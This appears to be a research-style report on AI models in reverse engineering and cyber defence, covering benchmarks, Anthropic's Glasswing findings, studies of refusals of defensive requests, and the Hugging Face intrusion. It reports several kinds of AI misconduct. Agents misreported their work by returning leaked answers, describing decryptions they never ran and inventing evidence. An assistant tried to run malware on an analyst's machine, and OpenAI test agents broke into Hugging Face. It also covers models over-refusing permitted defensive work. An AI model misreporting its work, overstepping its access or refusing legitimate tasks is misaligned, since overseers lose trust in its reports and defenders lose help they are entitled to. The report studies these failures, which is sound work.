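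Reports suggest that newer models help both less experienced and more experienced people. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos could find more "with a weaker prompt" than earlier models, which lowers the barrier to entry. In the same story, Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, said it helped experienced practitioners reduce false positives. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), much still depends on how well people direct these systems and validate their output. These are early users' impressions, and nobody in either story measured the gain by skill level.

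The experiment used models that are now very old. Participants could choose one of three OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Google's Gemini Pro. Anyone who was unsure got GPT-4o. The built-in features also worked on only one function at a time. Current agents can fetch the next function, run the program and test suspected vulnerabilities, so the poor results for finding vulnerabilities are the part of the study most likely to be out of date.

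### Estimated time savings on real malware

The NDSS programs were small exercises without obfuscation. In *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025), Apvrille and Nakov analyzed real malware for Linux and internet-connected devices. They used R2AI, which connects language models to the free disassembler Radare2. The models they used were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and one from Mistral. For three samples, they compared their findings with published reports by other researchers who had not used AI.

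They judged the quality to be equal or better. For the malware Devura, the assistant worked out the format of the program's arguments, which the published report had not mentioned. For Goldoon, it explained the encryption more fully than the human analysts had, but got the address the malware contacts wrong. Apvrille and Nakov then estimated how long each analysis would take at the same quality:

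| Estimated working days | Devura | Goldoon | RudeDevil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 |
| With AI | 2 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| Saved, on a cautious estimate | 1–2 | 0.5 | 1–3 |

Nobody timed these analyses. The other researchers had not said how long they took, so Apvrille and Nakov estimated the times from their own experience. They warned that any figure could be off by a day, which is more than the total time saved on Goldoon. The models or the analysts may also have benefited from the published reports, which were available before the comparison.

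The study suggests that experienced analysts save time, whereas the NDSS experts gained almost nothing. Both findings may be right, because real malware takes days to analyze and includes a lot of routine work that an assistant can take over, while the NDSS programs took about an hour. But the NDSS participants also felt they were faster, and the experts among them mostly weren't, so the estimated savings are fairly weak evidence.

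The descriptions of errors are more useful. The assistant invented two commands for one piece of malware and described code as manipulating a network address when the code only printed it. It also often left out details. In one session it tried to start a debugger, which would have run the malware on the analyst's own machine, but R2AI's built-in human review stopped it. A novice would have had more trouble noticing these problems. Apvrille and Nakov concluded that an experienced analyst had to guide the assistant constantly.

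### Quarkslab's agents and the answers they did not earn

In 2026 the security company Quarkslab tested AI agents on reverse engineering with almost no analyst involvement, because a customer had claimed that AI made obfuscation pointless. It gave Claude Code agents a series of increasingly protected binaries and asked them to recover hidden text. The agents ran mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, and on Opus 5 in later sessions. Quarkslab gave them 80 minutes because recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average at the time.

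In some sessions the agents did the work properly, but Quarkslab never saw one undo a protection. The agents worked around the obfuscated code without understanding it, and the company concluded that obfuscation still raises an attacker's costs. Quarkslab did not publish a success rate or the number of sessions, and no human analysts tried the same binaries.

Quarkslab is unusually open about what went wrong with its own setup. One agent found an answer key that had been left in its workspace, returned the correct text and described a decryption it had never carried out. In some other sessions, the answer came from an earlier challenge that happened to have the same solution. In a follow-up test with a phone app, the agent was supposed to analyze the app's code but took the secret from a server running on the same computer.

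Even without such leaks, the agents' reports were unreliable, and the agents sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Several agents presented a script as working out the answer by emulating the program, when it just printed the answer. When Quarkslab added protections that check whether someone is watching the program, agents repeatedly described the harmless test program as malware, sometimes with invented evidence. One agent misread an abbreviation in a file name and spent part of its session on an unrelated processor.

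Quarkslab writes, "Report quality is uncorrelated with whether the work happened." This is a serious problem for malware analysts, who usually need to know how a program works and can do little with a correct answer if the explanation is made up. An attacker who only wants the hidden text may not care. The experiment is too loosely designed to show how often an agent would satisfy either of them, but it shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that the agent analyzed the binary.

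### Current scores on binary analysis

Benchmarks test many models on the same tasks, which gives a better idea of how much models have improved since GPT-4o. *CREBench* (2026), published in April, also compares models with human experts. Its 432 challenges involve finding the algorithm, the key and finally a hidden text in binaries that use encryption. The best of eight models scored 64 out of 100, compared with an average of 92 for the experts, and recovered 59 percent of the hidden texts. *REBENCH* (2026), also published in April, found that models still had difficulty recovering the names and types that compiling removes.

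In May, *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave three models executables and asked them to find an input that each program would accept. With three attempts allowed, the models solved five, two and one of the six harder newly generated tasks. Six tasks can separate a strong model from a weak one but are too few to measure the gap precisely. All these scores predate Fable 5 and GPT-6, so the experts' lead in April may have shrunk or disappeared.

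*Reveree* (September 2026) checks how models reach their answers, a check that would have helped Quarkslab. It scored nine Claude and GPT-5 models on their progress through 88 contest challenges and tested whether they had memorized the solutions. Larger, newer or more expensive models were not reliably better, so a security team can't assume that the latest model is the best for its binaries.

The newest and most demanding test is *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Seven models looked for flaws in twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without source code or any hint about where to look. Each agent had a disassembler, a debugger and isolated virtual machines. To get credit, it had to submit a program that crashed Windows and explain the cause. An automated judge repeated every crash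 on fresh machines, and a language model checked the explanation and removed duplicates.

The agents found flaws in all twelve components, including 146 flaws that were previously unknown and still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. The model fees were $53,500, about $370 for each of those 146 flaws. The leading closed models each found 25 to 116 distinct flaws, and the three open-weight models each found 13 to 19. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost a twentieth as much as the closed Grok 4.7 and found flaws with a slightly higher estimated bounty value.

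The assistant in the NDSS study led people to look for an overflow that did not exist, whereas these agents found real flaws and confirmed them by producing crashes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the NDSS assistant couldn't test anything, but the NDSS result clearly no longer describes what the best systems can do.

Kim and colleagues also varied the tools available to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to measure how much the disassembler contributes. They compared the results with those from Ghidra plus Microsoft's symbol files, which supply the original function names.

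| Tools available to GPT-6 Sol | Distinct flaws reported |
|---|---|
| Ghidra with symbols | baseline |
| Ghidra without symbols | 37 percent fewer |
| No disassembler connected | 67 percent fewer |
| IDA Pro or Binary Ninja | about 20 percent more |

So the model depends on the reverse-engineering tool nearly as much as a person does. This complicates the comparison between restricted assistants and unrestricted tools, because much of the assistant's ability to analyze binaries comes from the tools. It also means that someone with an open-weight model and a free copy of Ghidra already has a working setup that no provider can filter, though it is weaker than what the best hosted models offer.

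The benchmark didn't include human kernel specialists, so it doesn't measure how much time the agents would save them. Many of the flaws it counts may also only crash the machine, which falls short of an attack.

### What Mythos changed, according to Epoch AI

Most evidence from outside the laboratory concerns Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, and most of it is about source code. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It treated finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate abilities and reached different conclusions about them.

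Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Many of these benchmarks give the model a known flaw to exploit, so they don't measure how well it finds flaws.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Among 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the organizations were also searching far more. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Epoch AI thought Mythos's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

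A few days earlier, the security expert Bruce Schneier had gone further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), calling it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's review partly supports that view, since it found no clear evidence of a large gain in finding flaws, but it doesn't support extending the view to exploits. This suggests that the unusual ability in mid-2026 was turning flaws into attacks, which matters for deciding which requests to restrict.

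### Findings and fixes in Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software, and publishes the results on a dashboard and in a ledger of individual findings. The security company VulnCheck has been checking these figures. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted only 217 findings marked as fixed after seven months, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

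The dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes for the same date, November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

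The gap between 629 and 217 probably comes from timing. Anthropic hides the details of a finding in the ledger until its disclosure period ends, so the dashboard can count a patch before the ledger shows it. The counts of reported findings fit this explanation, since 4,866 plus 217 is 5,083, close to the dashboard's 5,087. This delay would also explain why the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, as reported in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The dashboard's count rose by 208 in roughly the same period.

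Maintainers have patched about 12 percent of the findings Anthropic has reported, according to its dashboard. That share is low, but Anthropic reported many of the findings only recently. Critics have instead divided the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which makes the project look worse than it is. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it.

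Anthropic's accuracy figure needs a similar correction. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of what they reviewed, but that includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of its reports to maintainers without this review. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Claude and the maintainers rated the severity of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. This casts some doubt on Epoch AI's view that the model is good at judging severity.

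Two maintainers reported very different accuracy from Anthropic's scanner. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the data-transfer project curl, had assessed or begun to assess 34 reports by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. The maintainer of Radare2, the disassembler in the R2AI study, is known as pancake and received 372 reports. He writes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he could test every one and spotted no false positives, although he had already fixed everything that OpenAI's tools had found earlier in the year. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so there was probably less left to find.

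The ledger also omits many of the flaws that companies fix in their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained more than five times the usual number of patches. According to pancake, one version of Firefox included 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos found, more than the ledger's total.

Still, finding flaws has become faster than fixing them, and models don't yet reliably close that gap. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser safeguards for verified defenders, to patch six serious flaws. Few of the patches both blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's other behavior unchanged. This study also used source code. Someone who finds a flaw in a binary usually can't write the patch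 and has to wait for the software's maker to fix it.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could trace to Anthropic, and sees this as evidence that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but private reporting is supposed to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them, so a successful reporting program would also produce a low number.

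### What each kind of study can measure

Of these studies, only the NDSS experiment isolates what an assistant adds to a person's work, but it measures understanding and uses old models and small programs. The R2AI comparison covers realistic work but relies on estimated times. Benchmarks measure what a model can do with good tools and a fixed budget, so they provide little evidence of how much it would help a particular analyst. The Glasswing figures come from real software, but they depend on spending, reporting rules and volunteer maintainers' free time as well as the model's ability.

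A repeat of the NDSS experiment with current agents is missing. Novices and experts would all have Ghidra and a debugger, and half of them would also have an agent. The researchers would count confirmed flaws and measure the time lost to false leads. This would directly estimate how much an agent helps people at each skill level.

None of these studies measures harm. Researchers can't give attackers a stronger model and count the victims, so evidence about harm has to come from real incidents.

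## Measurements of how often assistants block defenders

IDA Pro and Ghidra have no filter, so they have no refusal rate. Researchers have tested how often AI assistants refuse defensive requests, and Anthropic has published a few figures on how often its safeguards trigger. The results range from under 5 percent to 100 percent, largely because the studies and Anthropic count different things.

### Requests from a student competition

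*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 exchanges, each a single request and answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The event permitted what the students were doing, so most refusals were probably mistakes. A few are easier to understand. For example, one student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, which an attacker might also want.

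| Model | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5 percent |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6 percent |
| All three | 12.2 percent |

All three models date from 2024. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2, and newer open-weight models have overtaken Llama 3.3. The study covered only the text of the answers and measured refusals by the models themselves, so it can't show how often a separate classifier like the one on Fable 5 would block the same requests.

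The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening (closing unneeded services and tightening settings), 34.3 percent about malware analysis, 22.7 percent about vulnerability assessment, 18.9 percent about incident response and none about log analysis. The malware category is the most relevant to this report because it includes every request that mentioned reverse engineering, disassembling or decompiling.

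### How reliable the refusal labels are

A script classified answers as refusals by searching for telltale phrases. Most of these are clear, such as "I can't help". But the script also counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" or "could be used for", and a helpful answer about a suspicious file could contain both. This probably inflated the malware figure. It might also explain why the hardening figure was the highest, although hardening requests have little need to mention attacks.

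Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The script had marked 50 percent of them as refusals, while the researchers, by majority verdict, marked 35 percent. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

That doesn't quite follow. The script marked only 12.2 percent of the full set but half of the sample, so the sample contained a much higher share of suspected refusals. The agreement figures imply that the researchers accepted about 65 of the 100 marked answers as refusals and found 5 more among the 100 unmarked ones. If the same proportions hold across all 2,390 exchanges, the true rate is also about 12 percent, because the refusals the script missed roughly cancel its false alarms. This estimate relies on only five missed refusals, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower. The overall rate is still more reliable than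 the rates for single tasks, where the two kinds of error may not cancel.

### Security words and claims of authorization

Campbell and colleagues also compared requests containing any of eleven words that both attackers and defenders use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", with requests containing none of them. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests with these words and 11.2 percent of those without. The two groups contained different requests, although the researchers call them equivalent in meaning, and those with words like "payload" may have asked for something riskier.

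The listed words also explain fewer of the refusals than the ratio suggests. These rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a listed word, and that those requests account for roughly 36 of the 291 refusals. The researchers also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one that used only the presence of a listed word or a claim of authorization scored 0.57. So the models seem to react to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which a malware analyst can't easily avoid by choosing other words.

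Surprisingly, the models refused more often when students claimed authorization by mentioning that they were on the defending team or taking part in the competition. They refused 21.8 percent of these requests, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. They refused 50 percent of requests that had both a claim of authorization and a listed word, but that figure seems to be based on only about ten requests.

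To test whether the claim itself caused refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite requests without it. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but the researchers describe rewriting the *refused* requests. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try without changes, and the study doesn't include a control for this.

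Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust claims of authorization because people trying to get around safeguards often make them. Anyone can type that they have permission, so it is reasonable for a model to give the claim little weight. Treating it as a warning sign makes sense only if attackers use it more often than defenders do, which can't be established from a study that includes no requests from attackers. At the least, defenders shouldn't expect a sentence about their job to be as effective as a verified account.

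A competition also differs from ordinary work. Students face many intrusions within hours, on systems that are new to them, while a professional may spend a week on one binary. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score but report no result, so it is unclear whether the refusals lowered any team's score.

### Tests on newer models

Later models give more extreme results. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 20 practice web servers with deliberate flaws. The servers were harmless, but were shown to the models with the addresses of real websites. Refusal rates ranged from 3 percent for Nemotron Super 120B to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex.

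A model has a decent reason to refuse when it is given a real organization's address, so the high refusal rates are not as bad as they look. The results were more worrying on a harder version of the test built around real websites, where the researchers wanted the models to refuse. Six of the eight models refused at most 5 percent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 never refused, so a model that is strict on one test can be lax on another.

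The most recent test is also the most useful for this comparison, because it scores helpful answers and refusals together. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, published in November, took 430 known flaws and gave ten models three jobs for each:

- find and explain a flaw in the source code
- write a proof of concept for the flaw
- write a working exploit

The researchers counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 according to how much of an attacker's work it would do. A proof of concept rated 1 only shows that the flaw is reachable, while one rated 4 achieves the attacker's aim with almost no changes. The main results treat 1 and 2 as safe. The 16-character label from the first section would count as safe, since it only writes one zero byte past the end of a buffer.

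Saebo and colleagues checked this scale by giving two open-weight models a finished proof of concept and asking for an exploit. With a proof of concept rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 flaws, up from 15 without it, and MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded on 26, up from 21. With a proof of concept rated 3, DeepSeek's successes rose from 14 to 17 of 24 flaws and MiMo's from 11 to 18. So the higher ratings mark answers that bring an attacker closer to an exploit.

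Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones. The other two closed models helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling dangerous proofs of concept from harmless ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. On the tasks the researchers could check automatically, the open-weight models succeeded at 62 to 68 percent of the safe ones and 59 to 64 percent of the risky ones.

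Pairs of experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe only 82 percent of the time, so no model could have satisfied them all. Some refusals of requests that the researchers labeled "safe" also follow the providers' published rules, such as OpenAI's practice of reserving proof-of-concept work for approved users, and aren't errors by the filter.

The range of 28 to 62 percent is for finding and triggering flaws in source code. The test didn't include requests to explain a decompiled function or summarize a piece of malware. Refusals of that kind of work could be much rarer, but they could also be more common because Anthropic restricts some work on binaries that it allows on source code.

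### Why 5 percent of sessions can mean half of security sessions

Anthropic gave a much lower figure when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered, on average, in less than 5 percent of sessions. That figure predates a classifier added in July, which Anthropic acknowledged flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

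Anthropic's figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, so it isn't an error rate, though some people have taken it for one. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called it "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and reported that legitimate security prompts had set off the safeguards far more often in the team's own testing. Both reports can be true, because Anthropic's figure covers all sessions, including those unrelated to security.

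Anthropic could truthfully report that its safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions even if they blocked half of all security sessions. Suppose that 4,000 of 100,000 sessions involve security work, and that the safeguards trigger in half of those and in 1 percent of the rest. That makes 2,000 plus 960 sessions, or just under 3 percent of the total. Anthropic hasn't published the share of sessions that involve security, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the safeguards block defenders.

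The same effect has been measured in another field. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with blocked questions passed to Opus 4.8 and once with blocks counted as failures. The overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but the score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent.

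Counting by session also doesn't show how much of the work a block affects. A session in which one question goes to the weaker model counts the same as one in which an analyst loses Fable for the rest of the day. The analyst needs to finish a task, which can take many requests. The IcedID sample in Talos' 2025 test had about 37 functions. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a classifier flags 2 percent of requests and the analyst asks about each function once. If the flags are independent, the chance of getting through all 37 without a block is 0.98 to the 37th power, or about 47 percent, so more than half of such analyses would be interrupted. Flags probably cluster, because code that sets off a classifier once may do so again. That would leave more analyses uninterrupted but interrupt the others more often.

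### Fewer blocks on Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. In its September launch post, *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company told users of the coding agent Claude Code to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than on Fable 5. Another drop followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's early testing, and that the company considers the new safeguards just as robust.

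Two cuts of 60 percent leave 16 percent of the original number, so a Fable 5.2 user may see about one block where a Fable 5 user saw six. This estimate is rough because the first figure covers only Claude Code, while the second also covers Anthropic's chat service and its Cowork product. It is also relative, so the actual rate now depends on the rate at the start. If half of a defender's sessions hit a block in the summer, about 8 percent would now. If a tenth did, under 2 percent would now.

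The September post's summary describes the improvement as 60 percent fewer false positives, but its detailed passage describes 60 percent fewer interventions, which include correct blocks. Part of the drop came from the company allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which it had restricted on Fable 5. That change benefits defenders, but it doesn't mean the classifier got better at telling defenders from attackers.

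People who work on binaries may have gained the least. Fable 5.1 still sends vulnerability scanning of binaries to an Opus model, along with penetration testing and exploit generation. A company may count these as correct blocks because its policy is to stop such requests from unverified users, while a tester with a signed contract would count them as false positives. A published false-positive rate will therefore depend on which definition the company uses. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use techniques for evading detection, but it prohibits this work and blocks it because attackers benefit far more.

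### Talos on the "safety penalty"

In August 2026, between the launch of Fable 5 and these improvements, Cisco Talos gave the name "safety penalty" to the friction that arises when guardrails meant to protect the general public get in the way of legitimate security work, for instance when a model declines to untangle obfuscated malware. After each refusal, the analyst has to do the job by hand, and the lost time matters most during a live attack.

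Talos doesn't measure the penalty. Its main evidence is one incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the rest is argument. It advises security teams to audit their own refusal rates, which is sensible because the published averages reveal little about any particular team. Teams would learn more by also recording the task and the time lost, because a refusal that takes ten seconds of rewording and one that stalls an investigation overnight both count as one.

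According to Talos, attackers face no such penalty because they can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse them, and those models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The CyberDualEval results support the claim about refusals and, for known flaws in source code, much of the claim about reasoning. The gap was wider on Windows kernel binaries, where each of the leading closed models in the benchmark by Kim and colleagues found more flaws than any open-weight model. Attackers who use open-weight models therefore also lose some capability, at least on difficult binaries, as do defenders who switch to them.

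Talos nevertheless wants defenders to have the final say over what their AI will do. It sets out four ways to get there:

- run a model on the organization's own hardware
- rent computing from a company that adds no filters of its own
- keep the hosted model and automatically pass refused requests to a smaller local one
- share a model among the organizations in an industry

The third is probably the most practical for a small team, since the team can still use the stronger model for every request it will answer. But the smaller model gets the requests that the stronger one refused, and may handle them badly.

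### What a filter's error rate means when attackers are rare

Most of a very accurate filter's blocks could still be mistakes, because defenders far outnumber attackers. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and that the filter catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags either 5 percent or 0.5 percent of the other 99,900.

| | 5 percent wrongly flagged | 0.5 percent wrongly flagged |
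|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 99 | 99 |
| Malicious requests let through | 1 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 2 percent | about 17 percent |

At the higher error rate, 98 out of 100 blocks would hit a legitimate user. Cutting false positives to a tenth would spare about 4,500 people's requests without letting any more attackers through, but five out of six blocks would still be wrong. The share of attackers matters just as much. If 1,000 of the requests were malicious, about 17 percent of blocks would be correct even at the 5 percent error rate, roughly the same as in the previous case. Providers don't publish the share of attackers, and they may not know it, because an attacker's request can look exactly like a defender's.

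A filter can be worthwhile even if most of its blocks are wrong. Suppose each wrong block wastes 20 minutes of a defender's time, valued at $100 an hour. The 4,995 wrong blocks would then cost about $166,500, or roughly $1,700 for each malicious request stopped. A serious ransomware attack on a hospital can cost millions and put patients at risk, so preventing even one would outweigh all the lost time. With the lower error rate, the cost falls to about $17,000, and the filter is much easier to justify.

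But blocking a malicious request doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, because the attacker may rephrase the request or do the work with an open-weight model and Ghidra. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a filter that catches 99 percent of them has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, which is one reason providers also review accounts over time. If blocking the 99 requests prevents no attacks, the filter has no benefit to weigh against the defenders it blocks.

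How much a block harms defenders is also uncertain. Twenty minutes is a reasonable guess for the time lost by an analyst who can finish the function in IDA, and Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model may reduce that. During an intrusion, however, a block could delay the discovery that an attacker is still inside, and the rare severe harm would then count against blocking rather than for it. Even an accurate refusal rate can't show whether a real filter does more good than harm. For that, a provider would need to estimate how many attacks its blocks prevent and how much damage they allow by delaying defenders.

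## Case reports of blocked defenders and of attackers using AI

AI providers have not published such an estimate, so the public debate relies heavily on individual cases. Defenders describe assistants refusing to help them, and AI companies and security firms describe assistants helping attackers. The best-documented refusal happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

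### The log Hugging Face had to read

Between July 9 and July 13, an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had closed the entry route, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials.

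The responders also had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They needed to put the events in order, list every credential the intruder had touched, collect signs of the intrusion to look for elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoy activity. If they missed a stolen credential and didn't replace it, the intruder might get back in.

Hugging Face published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which lists about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups. At one minute per action, a single analyst would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read them all. Hugging Face had AI agents analyze the log instead, and says this took hours rather than the usual days.

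### Which models refused

The team first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which included large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of how the intruder had controlled the attack. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." Exploits in an attack log can trigger a block even if the question about the log is harmless.

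Hugging Face did not name the models on July 16, but its July 27 report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian IT company noze, adds that the safeguards treated reverse engineering an exploit the same as launching one.

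Hugging Face's first disclosure, on July 16, said that using commercial models "did not work". The later account is milder, since "a large part" implies that Claude did some of the job. The first disclosure also refers to "providers" in the plural, so another company's models may have refused too.

Many of these blocks were probably false positives by Anthropic's own standards, since it classes incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign. Some requests may have been harder to classify, because explaining what an exploit does can look like developing one, and Anthropic blocks exploit development on Fable. Fable had returned less than two weeks earlier with the stricter classifier that followed the export order, but it is unknown whether that classifier caused any of Hugging Face's blocks.

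### The switch to GLM 5.2

Hugging Face moved the analysis to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June. According to noze, the team used its own computers to run a version compressed to need less memory. The model decoded most of the intruder's encrypted code and helped build an interface for exploring the recorded actions.

Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company, which Hugging Face calls a second benefit. This would have been a good reason to use a local model even if Claude had answered every question, because stolen credentials are risky to send to anyone.

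The company advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and running on their own hardware before an incident. It also wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and said it was sharing its experience with the providers involved.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less restrained. He argued that proprietary models are dangerous to rely on during an attack because they may refuse to examine malicious code or flag the user's account (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. As Forlini points out, Hugging Face's business is built around open models, and Delangue had already opposed restricting them. Four days after the first disclosure, the company's site carried a guide to self-hosting a model for cyber defense, with the incident as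 its opening example (Boudier, 2026, *Be Ready Before the Attack*).

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also commented on the case, writing that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security." A month earlier, he had argued for the government that Fable should be restricted because someone had got past one of its safeguards. It is hard to address both complaints, because a stricter filter might well have blocked even more of Hugging Face's log.

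### How much the case supports

The account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face alone, and the news stories about them repeat it. It is still fairly credible because the company described the task in detail and named the models, so Anthropic could dispute the account if it were wrong. But "a large part" isn't a number, and the July 16 disclosure doesn't give the time lost before the team changed models. It also leaves out whether Hugging Face had a verified account with looser safeguards, which would greatly affect what the case shows about trusted-access programs.

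Some retellings gave GLM a larger role. Shen (2026) is headlined *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai). In the July 20 Fortune story, Forlini wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM to detect the attack as well as understand it. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that a monitoring system that uses an unnamed language model detected the attack, and that it used GLM for forensic analysis. Someone who saw only the headlines might think the refusals had left the intruder in the system for longer, which Hugging Face did not claim.

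OpenAI confirmed that the intruder was a group of its own test agents, which outside investigators also documented in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test, and says its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. So the case is good evidence that filters can obstruct a defender, but it doesn't show a criminal getting past the filters on a public model or choosing an open-weight one to avoid them.

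### What the providers changed afterwards

OpenAI's published response mostly concerns its own agents. Its plan covers the security of its research systems, monitoring, training and incident response, but does not address the filters that blocked Hugging Face's analysts. That omission is reasonable if the only models that refused were Anthropic's.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would initially block some benign requests and that the company was working on improvements. Anthropic cut the number of cybersecurity blocks in September and again in November. In October it opened Defense Access, the approval tier that covers incident response and malware analysis. These changes would help a company in Hugging Face's position, but Anthropic had promised improvements before the incident,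 so the timing doesn't show that the incident caused them.

On November 24, Anthropic also opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is for customers whose conversations it does not retain (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This could ease the conflict between confidentiality and monitoring, but it doesn't in itself unblock responders.

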